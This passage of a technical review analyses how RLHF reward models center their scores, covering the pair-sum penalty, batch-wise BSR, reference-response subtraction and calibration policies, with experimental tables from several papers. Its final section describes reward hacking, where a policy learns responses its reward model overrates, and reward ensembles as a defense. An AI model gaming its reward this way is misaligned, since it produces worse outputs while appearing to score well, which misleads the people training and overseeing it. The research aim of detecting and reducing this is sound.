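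Unlike Eisenstein's team, Hong and colleagues wanted to reduce over-optimization, which they define as a reward model improving on its training data while getting worse on unfamiliar prompts or responses. They trace the problem to the vectors h, whose lengths vary more and more as the Bradley-Terry loss pushes scores apart. BSR is meant to limit this by restraining unusually large scores, and they report gains in several tests.

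The formula restrains large scores less directly than that description suggests. Raising any one score by a small amount ε raises the batch average by ε/(2|B|). The gradient of m² with respect to every score in the batch is therefore the same:

2m × 1/(2|B|) = m/|B|.

In a batch of two pairs with scores of 6, 1, 0 and −3, the average is 1, so BSR's gradient is 0.5λ for each score. A step against this gradient lowers every score by the same amount, which moves the −3 farther from zero. If the scores were 10 and −10 in one pair and 5 and −5 in the other, the average would be zero and BSR would not change any of them.

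The derivation in the first public version of the paper instead makes the gradient proportional to each individual score. That would lower the 6 and raise the −3, which fits the stated purpose, but it is the gradient for squaring each score separately, not for squaring the batch average. The difference matters because squaring each score shrinks margins directly. Anyone reproducing the results of Hong and colleagues should check whether their released code averages the scores before squaring them.

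As written, BSR could still affect the vectors through the shared weights. The reward head has no bias, so the batch's average score m equals w · h̄, where h̄ is the average of the vectors h in the batch. Pulling m toward zero makes w more nearly perpendicular to h̄. If most vectors point partly along h̄, a vector's length will then have less automatic effect on its score. BSR could therefore make scores less sensitive to vector length without the lengths having to become more alike.

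A batch can balance even when its prompts don't, so BSR has only a weak effect on prompt offsets. Let μ be the average score over the whole training set. The midpoint of a pair is s/2, and the batch average is the average of |B| midpoints. For randomly drawn batches, the expected value of its square is

E[m²] = μ² + Var(s/2)/|B|.

The first part pulls the global average toward zero. The second pulls the midpoints of different pairs toward one another, but dividing by the batch size makes this pull very small. Neither part depends on the margin within a pair.

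The pair-sum penalty has the expected value 4η[μ² + Var(s/2)], with no division by the batch size. With the settings in the two papers, its coefficient on μ² is 0.04, which is 40 times BSR's 0.001. Its coefficient on the variance is also 0.04, roughly 5,000 times BSR's 0.000008 or so. Eisenstein and colleagues used batches of 32 for summaries and 64 for the assistant. Because their pair-sum penalty is averaged over pairs, η = 0.01 gives it the same expected strength in both cases, whereas BSR's pull on prompt offsets weakens as the batch grows.

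Three small batches show what each penalty responds to. Each batch has two pairs, each with a margin of 1.5, so the Bradley-Terry loss is the same for all three. The values for the penalties on pair sums and single scores are per-pair averages before multiplying by η or λ.

| Scores in the two pairs | Pair sum squared | Each score squared | Batch mean squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.75, −0.75) and (0.75, −0.75) | 0 | 1.125 | 0 |
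| (2.0, 0.5) and (2.0, 0.5) | 6.25 | 4.25 | 1.56 |
| (2.0, 0.5) and (−0.5, −2.0) | 6.25 | 4.25 | 0 |

In the last row, one prompt's scores are too high and the other's are too low by the same amount. The offsets cancel, so the BSR penalty is zero.

The average also has to be taken over the whole batch, which large training runs divide among several processors. If four processors each average their own 32 pairs instead of pooling all 128, the variance term becomes four times as large. The pair-sum penalty avoids this problem because it needs only the two scores in a pair.

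BSR seems to bring the general level of scores near zero. Hong and colleagues plotted average rewards during policy training with two reward models built on the same 8-billion-parameter language model. The rewards ran from about −11 to −5 with a public reward model trained without BSR, and from about −1 to 1 with their own BSR model. Another team trained the public model, so the penalty may not account for the whole difference.

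### Settings in TRL and EasyDeL

TRL implements the pair-sum penalty with the setting `center_rewards_coefficient`, which is the η in the loss. For users who turn it on, Hugging Face recommends 0.01, the value Eisenstein and colleagues used in their experiments.

TRL users can combine the penalty with another change to the loss, which Meta used for its Llama 2 models. When labelers rate how much better one response is, the trainer can subtract a target m from the margin d, giving −log σ(d − m). The example in Hugging Face's index sets m to 1 for "significantly better" and to one-third for "slightly better." This loss still depends only on d, so for isolated pairs the penalty can pull s to zero without raising the loss. When pairs share responses, larger targets make the conflict worse because they call for larger margins.

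EasyDeL has a setting with the same name but a default of 0.1. Zare Chavoshi (2025) writes in *Source code for easydel.trainers.reward_trainer.reward_config* that the setting is meant to keep the mean reward at zero and prevent rewards from drifting. The usage example in the same file sets it to 0.01, the value Eisenstein's team used, so omitting that line makes the penalty ten times as strong.

If EasyDeL computes the same penalty as TRL, that factor of ten would be harmless for isolated pairs, but not for a network that generalizes. In the example with equal numbers of good and bad responses, raising η from 0.01 to 0.1 lowers the best margin from 1.33 to 0.72. The model would predict that 67 percent of people prefer the good response, when the true figure is 82 percent. It would still rank the good response higher, so measuring accuracy alone would not reveal the change.

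Engineers can look for this effect by comparing predicted probabilities with people's choices on held-out pairs. To check the centering itself, they need the average of s² as well as the average score. Large prompt offsets of opposite sign can cancel in the average score, as in the last row of the table, but they still increase the average of s².

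## Do centering penalties make reward models more accurate or robust?

Accuracy tests usually check whether a reward model gives the better of two responses to the same prompt a higher score. Shifting both scores by the same amount doesn't change which is higher, so centering can't improve accuracy by itself. A centering penalty can help only if it also changes the margins between scores during training. Hong and colleagues report that their batch-wise penalty, BSR, does this and makes reward models more robust. Three later teams found no gain in accuracy from a centering penalty alone.

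### Centering with a frozen network

Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran the most tightly controlled comparison in *PerSPL*. They trained reward models for individual users, each of whom supplied few comparisons. They froze an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model and trained only a small linear head on its vectors h. They added λ times the squared mean of each pair's scores to the comparison loss. The squared mean is a quarter of the squared sum, so their λ of 0.01 is as strong as η = 0.0025 in the pair-sum penalty. The heads with and without the penalty started from the same weights and were trained on the same data in the same order.

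The centering penalty barely changed accuracy on held-out pairs. Over five random seeds, accuracy changed by −0.02 ± 0.14 points on HelpSteer2, a set of rated assistant responses, and by 0.00 ± 0.36 points on Reddit summaries (95 percent intervals). The held-out Bradley-Terry loss fell slightly, by 0.006 on HelpSteer2 and 0.002 on the summaries. A stronger penalty (λ = 1) worsened the fit, raising the loss by 0.07 and 0.08 respectively.

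The penalty changed how scores compare across prompts. Xu and colleagues measured this with a cross-prompt loss, which applies the logistic loss to a preferred response from one pair and a rejected response from another.

They also derive a bound for this. Let d be the margin of a pair and m its midpoint. If a preferred response comes from pair 1 and a rejected one from pair 2, the difference between their scores is

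(d₁ + d₂)/2 + (m₁ − m₂).

The second term acts as noise, and it raises the average logistic loss by at most a quarter of the variance of the midpoints:

cross-prompt loss ≤ Bradley-Terry loss + Var(m)/4.

In the experiments, the penalty lowered the cross-prompt loss in all 70 matched comparisons. However, this loss treats every preferred response as better than every rejected one, even when they answer different prompts. That is wrong when both responses to one prompt are good and both responses to another are bad. Part of the improvement therefore comes from how the loss defines a correct ranking.

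Xu and colleagues wanted comparable scores for a practical reason. They had a large pool of single responses with no labels, and they wanted the reward model to label the clear cases as good or bad and then train on its own labels. That requires a threshold that works across prompts. With 150 Reddit comparisons per user, accuracy for the users in the training data came out as follows:

| | Comparisons only | Comparisons and self-labeled responses |
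|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 69.0% | 62.5% |
| Penalty (λ = 0.01) | 69.1% | 70.9% |

In all four settings tested, self-labeling made the model worse without the centering penalty (by 2.9 to 6.5 points) and better with it (by 0.5 to 1.8 points). Without the penalty, the model presumably treated prompts with high scores as prompts with good responses. So centering can lead to a more accurate model if a later training step uses the scores of single responses.

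The network was frozen, so the penalty could not change the vectors h, and the experiment can't test Hong and colleagues' explanation that BSR improves those vectors.

### The hidden-state-norm hypothesis

The vector h is also called the *hidden state*, and its length ‖h‖ is its norm. With no bias in the head, a score can be written as

r = ‖w‖ · ‖h‖ · cos ψ,

where ψ is the angle between w and h. Hong and colleagues found that ‖w‖ starts near 1 and stays there, between about 0.98 and 1.005 after training. Larger margins therefore have to come from h. During Bradley-Terry training, the distance between the vectors for the preferred and rejected responses grew, and it varied more and more from pair to pair.

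From this they hypothesize that reward models do badly on unfamiliar text mainly because the norms of their hidden states come to vary too much. They draw on earlier work on image classifiers, which grow overconfident as their outputs get larger. Their plots show that with BSR the norms vary less and stay in a similar range on familiar and unfamiliar data.

This argument has a gap, because growing distances between vectors don't imply that their lengths vary more. Two vectors of equal length can be far apart if they point in different directions.

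The norms in their plots also vary little. For the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, they range from about 90.75 to 92.75, probably because Llama networks already rescale these vectors in their last step. If the direction stayed the same, going from the shortest vector to the longest would raise a score of 3.00 to only 3.07. For the Qwen model of the same size, the range is about 7 percent, which would raise the score to 3.21. Most of the difference between high and low scores must therefore come from direction. The variation in length could be a symptom of overfitting without being its cause.

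### Tests against a gold model

To measure robustness, the team needed a way to rate any response, so they used ArmoRM, an existing reward model, instead of human labelers. Researchers call such a stand-in a *gold model*. ArmoRM's scores determined which response counted as preferred in both training and testing.

The prompts came from UltraFeedback, a data set with four responses to each prompt from a pool of 17 language models. The reward models trained on 51,200 prompts with two responses each, and then faced four tests:

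- **In-domain:** the other two responses to the training prompts.
- **Prompt-disjoint:** new prompts, with responses from the same 17 language models.
- **Response-disjoint:** the training prompts, with responses from four new language models.
- **Mutual-disjoint:** new prompts and the four new language models.

The in-domain test measures accuracy. The other tests use Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.6 means the reward model agrees with ArmoRM on 80 percent of pairs.

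| Reward model | In-domain accuracy, plain | In-domain accuracy, BSR | Mutual-disjoint τ, plain | Mutual-disjoint τ, BSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion | 81.32% | 81.30% | 0.507 | 0.521 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 84.15% | 84.23% | 0.557 | 0.557 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 84.78% | 84.91% | 0.609 | 0.631 |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 84.96% | 85.41% | 0.587 | 0.611 |

BSR made almost no difference on familiar data. On the mutual-disjoint test, it helped both 3-billion-parameter models. The larger gain was 0.024, which means agreement on about 1.2 percent more pairs. BSR helped the smallest model less and the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model hardly at all. Hong and colleagues note that the benefit grows with model size within each family.

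BSR raised τ for both familiar and unfamiliar styles of response, but it did little to close the gap between them. For the plain 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, τ fell from 0.705 on new prompts to 0.587 when the responses also came from new language models, a drop of 0.118. With BSR, the drop was 0.110.

Hong and colleagues also compared BSR with three other losses. A hinge loss stops pushing a pair's scores apart once their margin reaches a set value. A normalized loss divides the margin by √((r⁺)² + (r⁻)²), so making both scores larger brings no benefit. BT-DR adds −log σ(r⁺) − log σ(−r⁻) to the usual loss, which pushes the preferred score up and the rejected score down. They predicted that BT-DR would make the model worse by encouraging larger margins, and it did. On the mutual-disjoint test with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, τ was 0.569 for the hinge loss, 0.556 for BT-DR and 0.528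 for the normalized loss, all below the plain model's 0.587.

Two of these losses also center the scores, though the team did not choose them for that. The extra terms in BT-DR add up to 1.10 for a pair with scores of 2.0 and 0.5, and shifting the pair to 0.75 and −0.75 lowers the total to 0.77. The normalized loss also pushes scores toward equal and opposite values whenever the model ranks a pair correctly. Both losses did worse than plain Bradley-Terry in every test, so centering scores during training is not enough to make a reward model robust.

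### Hard and easy pairs

Hong and colleagues then switched to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a public set of 80,000 preference pairs from Skywork, an AI company. They tested the resulting models on RM-Bench, which separates the quality of a response's content from the appeal of its style. In easy pairs, the better response also has the more attractive style. In normal pairs the styles match, and in hard pairs the worse response has the more attractive style.

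| BSR weight λ | Hard | Normal | Easy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.8% | 74.0% | 88.4% | 70.1% |
| 0.0001 | 47.9% | 74.3% | 87.4% | 69.9% |
| 0.001 | 52.1% | 73.5% | 85.0% | 70.2% |
| 0.01 | 55.7% | 72.5% | 81.9% | 70.0% |

At the highest weight, hard accuracy is 7.9 points higher than with no penalty, but easy accuracy is 6.5 points lower and normal accuracy 1.5 points lower. The overall score, the average of the three, hardly changes.

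We can explain this pattern by treating a margin as the sum of a content part and a style part. Style helps the reward model on easy pairs and misleads it on hard ones, so giving style less weight raises accuracy on hard pairs and lowers it on easy ones. On this reading, BSR makes the reward model less dependent on style but no better at judging content. Accuracy fell slightly on normal pairs, which are the cleanest test of content.

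That could still be a good trade. Hong and colleagues cite RM-Bench's finding that hard accuracy is the best predictor of how well a policy turns out, while easy accuracy predicts almost nothing. They chose λ = 0.001 for their policy training as a compromise.

The λ = 0 row is an imperfect baseline because it is Skywork's published model, not one the team retrained without the penalty. The λ = 0.0001 model is a more reliable baseline, since the team trained it and the penalty is almost absent. Hard accuracy still rises by 7.8 points from λ = 0.0001 to λ = 0.01, so the trade-off does seem to come from BSR.

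It is less clear how such a weak penalty does this. With λ = 0.001 and an average score of 1, BSR's gradient on each score is about 180 times smaller than the Bradley-Terry gradient for a pair with a margin of 1.5. BSR pushes every score in the same direction, so its effects on the shared weights add up across a batch, but a 4-point gain on hard pairs from raising λ from 0.0001 to 0.001 is still surprisingly large.

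The team also looked for overfitting in the hidden states themselves, using their *effective rank*. This number estimates how many independent directions a set of vectors really uses. If the vectors spread evenly over ten directions, it is 10. If one direction accounts for 90 percent of the spread and another for 10 percent, it is about 1.4. (The formula takes the singular values of the matrix of hidden states, divides them by their sum, and raises e to the power of their entropy.)

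| Reward model | Effective rank on training data | Effective rank on RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 23.34 | 33.76 |
| BSR | 33.45 | 33.59 |

Hong and colleagues take the jump in the first row as a sign that the plain model represented its training data in too few directions and so missed distinctions that matter elsewhere. But the two models have nearly the same effective rank on the unfamiliar data, RM-Bench. The plain model is again Skywork's, so other differences in training could explain its more compact representation of the training data.

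### Do other teams find the same benefit?

In *When Distance Distracts*, Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested BSR on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with 80,000 preference pairs. They measured accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark covering chat, safety and reasoning.

| Training method | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 95.25% | 40.35% | 77.97% | 75.41% | 72.25% |
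| BSR | 95.25% | 40.35% | 78.92% | 74.40% | 72.23% |
| Layer normalization | 94.97% | 41.34% | 79.46% | 73.22% | 72.25% |
| NormBT | 95.81% | 39.80% | 77.97% | 80.71% | 73.57% |

BSR left the RewardBench average unchanged and matched the plain model exactly in two of the four categories. The model was small, and Hong and colleagues also saw little benefit in some of their small models. RewardBench doesn't separate style from content, so its averages could also hide gains on hard pairs that were offset by losses on easy ones, or the reverse.

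The row for layer normalization is direct evidence on the norm hypothesis, because layer normalization rescales each hidden state to a standard size before it reaches the head. If uneven norms were the main cause of poor generalization, this rescaling should have helped, but the average stayed at 72.25 percent. The result comes from one small model on one benchmark, so it may not hold for Hong and colleagues' larger models.

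NormBT is Xie and colleagues' own method, and it starts from the distance between hidden states instead of their length. The gradient that a pair sends to the head's weights has size

σ(−d) · ‖h⁺ − h⁻‖.

The first factor measures how wrong the model is about the pair. The second is the distance between the two hidden states, which is unrelated to the error. Two solutions to a coding problem that differ in a single mistake have similar hidden states, so they produce a small update even when the model ranks them wrongly. A refusal and a harmful answer have hidden states that are far apart, so they produce a large update. NormBT corrects for this by multiplying each pair's loss by the running average distance divided by that pair's distance, which doubles the loss for a pair at half the average distance.

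The gain came almost entirely from reasoning, where Xie and colleagues had found the smallest distances. On RM-Bench, they compared only NormBT and the plain loss. Hard accuracy rose from 29.5 to 32.5 percent, while easy accuracy fell by less than a point. The overall score rose from 57.9 to 59.0 percent, whereas in Hong and colleagues' experiments BSR had left it roughly unchanged.

NormBT improves on Bradley-Terry training without centering the scores. Its loss depends only on margins, so the zero point remains as arbitrary as before. Even so, Hong and colleagues may well be right that Bradley-Terry training handles the distances between hidden states badly.

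The pair-sum penalty did worse than BSR in the one large test of it. In *BaseReward*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the best way to build a reward model that judges answers about images as well as text. They used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and about 200,000 preference pairs. When they raised the penalty's weight from 0 to 0.1, accuracy generally declined on several measures. They left the penalty out of their final model, which was trained on 2.8 million pairs and set new records on image-and-text benchmarks.

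The decline in accuracy means that the penalty changed which response scored higher in some pairs. Shrinking every margin by the same factor would have left accuracy unchanged. A weight of 0.1 is ten times what Eisenstein's team used, and it acts on the spread of pair midpoints tens of thousands of times more strongly than BSR did at λ = 0.001. Training the network to center so many different pairs may have made it less accurate at ranking the responses within them, but Zhang and colleagues don't investigate the cause.

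Di, Han and colleagues (2026) are more positive about the same penalty in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*. They used it in a reward model for mathematics and write that it separates good responses from bad ones more clearly. As evidence, they report that the finished model ranks 98.89 percent of 14,181 pairs correctly, with little overlap between the two groups of scores. But high accuracy in a model trained with the penalty doesn't show what the penalty contributed, and each pair contained a correct and an incorrect solution, which may be easy to tell apart without it.

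### Training a policy with BSR

A more robust reward model should also produce a better policy. Hong and colleagues tested this with RLOO, sampling two responses to each prompt. Offsets cancel in RLOO, so BSR can improve the policy only by changing the margins between responses' scores.

In the first experiment, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy against each of their 3-billion-parameter Qwen reward models, one plain and one with BSR, which had both been trained on the same data. ArmoRM's ratings of both policies rose at first. In the second half of training, they leveled off for the policy trained with the plain reward model but kept rising for the one trained with the BSR model. This suggests that the BSR model matches ArmoRM's ratings better on the kinds of responses a policy produces when trained to score highly. Because ArmoRM had also labeled the reward models' training data,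 the result doesn't show whether people would prefer the policy trained with the BSR model.

The second experiment used the 8-billion-parameter reward models and an outside judge, GPT-4. In AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4 compares a policy's answers with a fixed set of reference answers. The length-controlled version corrects for GPT-4's bias toward long answers.

| Policy | Length-controlled win rate | Average response length |
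|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 2.59% | 2,247 |
| RLOO with Skywork's reward model | 8.41% | 2,180 |
| RLOO with the BSR reward model | 9.02% | 1,337 |

Hong and colleagues describe this as a 7 percent gain in win rate and a 40 percent cut in length. The 7 percent is a relative gain; the difference is 0.61 percentage points, equivalent to about five more wins on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts. The 40 percent cut compares the BSR policy with the policy before reinforcement learning, but the cut is still 39 percent relative to the policy trained with Skywork's model.

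The difference in length is too big to dismiss, and offsets can't explain it. A difference in scale could matter, because RLOO doesn't remove scale and both runs used the same KL coefficient, β = 0.05. During training, the average reward rose by about 6 points with Skywork's model and by about 2 with the BSR model. If the BSR model's margins are three times smaller, the KL penalty holds its policy to the starting point as firmly as a β of 0.15 would with Skywork's model. That should have kept the length close to the original 2,247, but the BSR policy moved much further from it.

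The two reward models must therefore disagree about long and short responses. This fits the RM-Bench results. BSR made the reward model less dependent on style there, and the attractive styles in that benchmark are longer and more heavily formatted. However, this experiment has no equivalent of the λ = 0.0001 model to use as a better baseline. Skywork trained its reward model separately, so any difference between the two training recipes could also have changed how much the models favor length.

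## What does a score of zero mean under each method?

Comparisons between responses don't determine where zero falls on the score scale, so each centering method sets it using some group of responses. A score of zero can therefore mean different things in two reward models, even if they rank every pair of responses the same way.

| Centering method | Zero is the level of | Separate zero for each prompt? |
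|---|---|---|
| Pair-sum penalty | the midpoint between the two responses people compared | yes, as far as the network can manage |
| Batch-wise penalty (BSR) | the average response in the training data | no |
| Shift to human demonstrations | the average human-written answer | no |
| Shift to reference-policy samples | the average answer from the starting model | no |

### The midpoint of a pair

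If the pair-sum penalty centers a pair perfectly, the preferred response scores half the margin and the other scores minus half the margin. A score of 0.75 then means a lead of 1.5 over the other response, so the model predicts that 82 percent of people would prefer it. The score doesn't measure whether either response is good on its own.

Suppose we could measure quality on one scale for all prompts, in the same units as the scores. Prompt A has two excellent answers, at 6 and 5, and prompt B has two bad ones, at −5 and −6. The penalty pulls each pair's average toward zero, and so pulls both pairs toward scores of 0.5 and −0.5. The weaker answer to A would then score a point below the stronger answer to B, although its quality is 10 points higher.

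A real network usually can't center pairs this completely. To cancel the difference between A and B, it has to predict from each prompt how good the compared answers were. Sometimes it can, because answers to easy factual questions are usually right and answers to hard proof problems are often wrong. But if A's answers were unusually good for that kind of prompt, the network can't predict that from the prompt, so part of the difference should remain in the scores. The better a network predicts typical answer quality from the prompt, the less its centered scores show which prompts got good answers.

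The remaining offset may also be unrelated to quality. For example, the network might score answers to French prompts 3 points higher because of how it encodes French. Comparisons between responses to the same prompt, including held-out comparisons, can't show whether the offset reflects quality. Checking that would require rating single responses or comparing responses to different prompts.

### Averages over many prompts

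With BSR, zero is roughly the average score of all the preferred and rejected responses in the training data, so its meaning depends on where those responses came from. If Hong and colleagues had replaced the weaker of their 17 language models with stronger ones, the same response would probably have received a lower score. This is also true of the pair-sum penalty, because better responses raise the midpoints of the pairs' scores.

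A shift to reference-policy samples gives zero a more useful meaning, but only for averages. Suppose engineers make the starting model's samples average zero and then score a new policy π on the same prompts. The new policy's average score is

E[r(x, y_π)] − E[r(x, y_ref)] = E[r(x, y_π) − r(x, y_ref)].

Each prompt's offset C(x) appears in both terms and cancels. An average score of 1 therefore means that the responses score one point higher on average than the starting model's, but a single score of 1 can't be read this way.

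This works only if both averages use the same mix of prompts. Ziegler and colleagues took the prompts for both from the same task. InstructGPT's prompts matched less closely, because contractors wrote some of the demonstration prompts, while reinforcement learning used customers' prompts.

Human-written answers aren't always a high standard, either. Ziegler and colleagues' summarization models mostly copied whole sentences from the original text, yet labelers preferred the models' summaries to the human-written ones. When scores are centered on human demonstrations, a positive score may therefore mean only that a response is better than a mediocre reference.

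### Where ordinary samples land

The reward models that Eisenstein and colleagues trained with the pair-sum penalty show how far from zero an ordinary response can land. The team scored single samples from its fine-tuned policies and averaged the results over 25 reward models of each size:

| Reward model parameters | Reddit summaries | Assistant replies |
|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 0.60 | 0.66 |
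| 770 million | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| 3 billion | 0.67 | 0.59 |

These appear to be raw scores, though the team doesn't say so. The paper calls them average rewards and mentions standardized scores only for a few example responses. Standardizing over these samples would have made the averages zero.

These samples can average above zero even if the penalty worked, because it centers only the responses people compared. For the assistant task, a 52-billion-parameter model wrote the compared replies, while the samples came from a smaller model fine-tuned on the preferred reply from each pair. The preferred reply in a centered pair scores above zero, so replies from a model that imitates preferred replies well should too. On the Bradley-Terry scale, a response scoring 0.6 to 0.8 would win about 65 to 69 percent of comparisons with a response scoring zero.

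However, part of the average could be a leftover offset, since an offset of 0.7 adds only 0.02 to the loss.

The team evaluated the summaries with a larger reward model, which had a different zero point. It gave average scores between −0.71 and −0.97 to the policies that the KL penalty had kept closest to the starting model. Summaries that a 220-million-parameter reward model had picked as the best of 64 averaged −0.24 under the larger model, even though it scored them above an ordinary sample on 68.5 percent of prompts.

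The smaller models and the evaluator learned from the same comparisons, but the smaller models scored ordinary summaries above zero and the evaluator scored them below. The evaluator was more accurate, at 79.5 percent on held-out pairs compared with 71.4 percent for the 3-billion-parameter models, so it may have detected flaws that the others missed. Its zero may also just correspond to a different level of quality. The models roughly agreed on assistant replies, where the evaluator gave average scores of 0.64 to 0.76 to the policies closest to the starting model.

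### Subtracting a reference for the same prompt

Subtracting the score of a reference response to the same prompt, as in the formula from the trlX write-up, removes prompt offsets exactly. If the resulting score is f, then under the Bradley-Terry model σ(f) is the predicted share of people who prefer the response to the reference. A score of zero therefore means a predicted even split, which engineers can test by asking people to compare the two responses. None of the four zeros in the first table corresponds to such a direct prediction.

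However, equal scores on two prompts mean equally good answers only if the references are equally good. An answer that beats a terrible reference by one point gets the same score as one that beats a superb reference by one point.

Averaging several reference answers makes the zero depend less on any one of them. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, sample k answers to each training prompt from the starting model before reinforcement learning begins. They subtract the mean score of those answers from every reward the policy receives on that prompt. A score of zero means that the policy's answer scored the same as the starting model's average for that prompt. Using four samples instead of one halves the sampling error in that average. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024)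 also describes a constant for each prompt that brings the mean reward close to zero, and says this helps stabilize training across prompts.

Shen and colleagues argue that the subtraction also makes training less sensitive to the reward model's mistakes. They consider rewards that are either 0 or 1. Let c₀ be the chance that a bad answer gets a 1, and c₁ the chance that a good answer gets a 0. If the policy answers well with probability p and the starting model with probability q, and the error rates are the same for both, the average difference in reward is

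(1 − c₀ − c₁)(p − q).

The subtraction removes c₀, which would otherwise raise the average reward on prompts where the reward model is too generous. The first factor shrinks the difference where the reward model often errs, but it would shrink the gap between good and bad answers without any subtraction. (The published theorem has a different expression in place of p − q, which can't be right in general. With no errors and p = q = 0.8, it gives an average difference of 0.19 when the true difference is zero.)

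### Choosing a standard for "good"

The reference can also be deliberately better than average. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) define a response as good if people would prefer it to a chosen reference. They call a reference level that is the same for every prompt "fundamentally not meaningful" because the unknown offset C(x) can put that level anywhere relative to the responses for each prompt.

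For harmlessness, the reference responses were variations on "I can't answer that". These refusals should be about equally harmless whatever the request, so scores relative to them may be nearly comparable across prompts.

A refusal would be a poor standard for helpfulness, so Wang and colleagues set zero at the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores on each prompt. A response at zero therefore scores higher than about 85 percent of the starting model's answers to that prompt. To estimate this percentile, they sampled 64 answers per prompt and trained two models to predict the mean and standard deviation of the scores from the prompt. If the scores follow a bell curve, the 85th percentile is about 1.04 standard deviations above the mean. The predicted mean includes the prompt offset C(x), so the subtraction removes the offset only as accurately as the model predicts it.

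When they trained for helpfulness and harmlessness together, they chose lower standards for helpfulness. They used the median of the starting model's scores for best-of-n and the 75th percentile for reinforcement learning, because they reasoned that a high standard was less necessary when the task was harder. These choices change which responses count as good, but not how responses compare with each other.

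### Matching a demonstration or beating an anchor

Rita, Strub and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, reward a policy for matching a demonstration's score instead of exceeding it. Their reward is

−[r(x, y) − r(x, y_demo)]².

C(x) cancels inside the brackets. Zero is now the highest possible reward. A response that scores 2 points above the demonstration gets −4, the same as one that scores 2 points below.

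The researchers distrust high scores, so they penalize them. In one experiment, they trained a language model (the policy) to continue movie reviews, using a sentiment classifier as the reward model. Ordinary reinforcement learning without a KL penalty brought the classifier's score near its maximum, but another language model rated the reviews' naturalness close to zero. Training the policy to match the demonstrations' scores avoided this, but it also gives the policy no incentive to do better than a weak demonstration.

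In their experiment with Reddit summaries, the demonstrations were model-written summaries that annotators had confidently preferred to an alternative. A score of zero therefore meant that a summary was as good as one of these, whereas in OpenAI's centered summarization scores it meant that a summary was as good as a person's.

In *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF*, Xu, Zuo and colleagues (2025) avoid scoring answers individually by giving the reward model the policy's answer and a fixed *anchor* answer together. The model estimates the probability that the policy's answer is better, once with the answers in each order, and the reward is the average of the two estimates. The neutral point is therefore 0.5 instead of zero.

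Averaging over both orders corrects for a bias toward one position. Suppose the two answers are identical but the model gives a 70 percent chance to whichever comes first. The policy's answer gets 0.7 in one order and 0.3 in the other, which average 0.5.

The prompt offset C(x) can still return in one of the two versions they tried. In that version, PPO's value function has to predict rewards without the anchor as an input, so its training targets come from an ordinary single-response reward model. That model's loss depends only on the difference between the answer's score and the anchor's, so C(x) is again unconstrained.

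This example shows how these choices change the reward for the same three responses to one prompt. Suppose the starting model's samples have a mean score of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and a demonstration, which is also the anchor, scores 2.5. The last column applies σ to the score difference, which is how Xu, Zuo and colleagues write the reward for a single-response reward model.

| Raw score | Lead over starting model's average | Lead over its 85th percentile | Match to demonstration | Chance of beating anchor |
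|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | −0.04 | −0.25 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.96 | −0.25 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 3 | 1.96 | −2.25 | 0.82 |

Adding 10 to every raw score for this prompt, including the references, would leave the last four columns unchanged.

### Calibration policies

A reference can also be a whole policy. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024) uses one in its method, VPO, which accounts for uncertainty about the true reward, since several reward models may fit the comparisons about equally well. When new comparisons arrive during training, VPO favors reward models that predict high rewards, which encourages the policy to explore. When the data are fixed, it favors models that predict low rewards, which makes the policy more cautious.

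VPO measures how promising a reward model r is by J*(r), the highest value of the KL-regularized objective that any policy can reach with r. Adding 10 to every score raises J* by 10 and leaves the Bradley-Terry loss unchanged. Without a fixed zero, the exploring version could improve its training objective without limit by raising all scores equally.

To prevent this, Cen and colleagues choose a fixed *calibration policy*, π_cal, and allow only reward models that satisfy

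E[r(x, y)] = 0, with y drawn from π_cal.

This condition constrains only the average over all prompts. Two equally common prompts with calibration averages of 5 and −5 satisfy it, just as two with averages of 0 do. That is enough for VPO because J* is also an average over prompts, so prompt offsets change it only by their mean.

Chen and colleagues build the same idea into the objective by subtracting the calibration policy's average score:

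J(r, π; π_cal) = E_π[r] − E_π_cal[r] − β · E[KL(π ‖ π_ref)].

Now every C(x) appears in both averages and cancels, so the reward model no longer needs a separate condition.

The choice of calibration policy affects what VPO trains the policy to do. For the policy π_r that maximizes the KL-regularized objective, the quantity

r(x, y) − β log[π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]

is the same for every response to a given prompt. Its average over prompts is J*, and we can calculate that average with responses from π_cal instead of π_r. Since r averages zero over those responses, only the second term remains:

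J*(r) = −β · E[log π_r(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)], with y drawn from π_cal.

A high J* therefore means that π_r makes the calibration policy's responses less likely than the reference policy does. The exploring version of VPO pushes the policy away from those responses, and the cautious version pulls it toward them. Cen and colleagues suggest two choices of calibration policy for the cautious version. Using the reference policy keeps the trained model near its starting point, while using the preferred answers in the data makes those answers more likely.

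## What does centering change in a reward ensemble?

A policy trained to score highly tends to find responses that its reward model overrates. The scores then keep rising while the responses stop improving or get worse, which researchers call *reward hacking*. One defense is to train several reward models on the same preferences and combine their scores. If the models make different mistakes, a response that one model overrates will probably get an ordinary score from the others. The rule for combining the scores is the *aggregator*, and a cautious aggregator gives a lower result when the models disagree.

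With a single reward model, best-of-n only compares scores on the same prompt, so the model's offset for that prompt cancels. An ensemble aggregator such as the minimum compares one model's score with another's, and each model has its own arbitrary offset on every prompt. Eisenstein and colleagues added the pair-sum penalty for this reason.

### Which aggregators depend on the offsets

Suppose that model m adds an offset cₘ(x) to its scores for prompt x. The mean over M models is then

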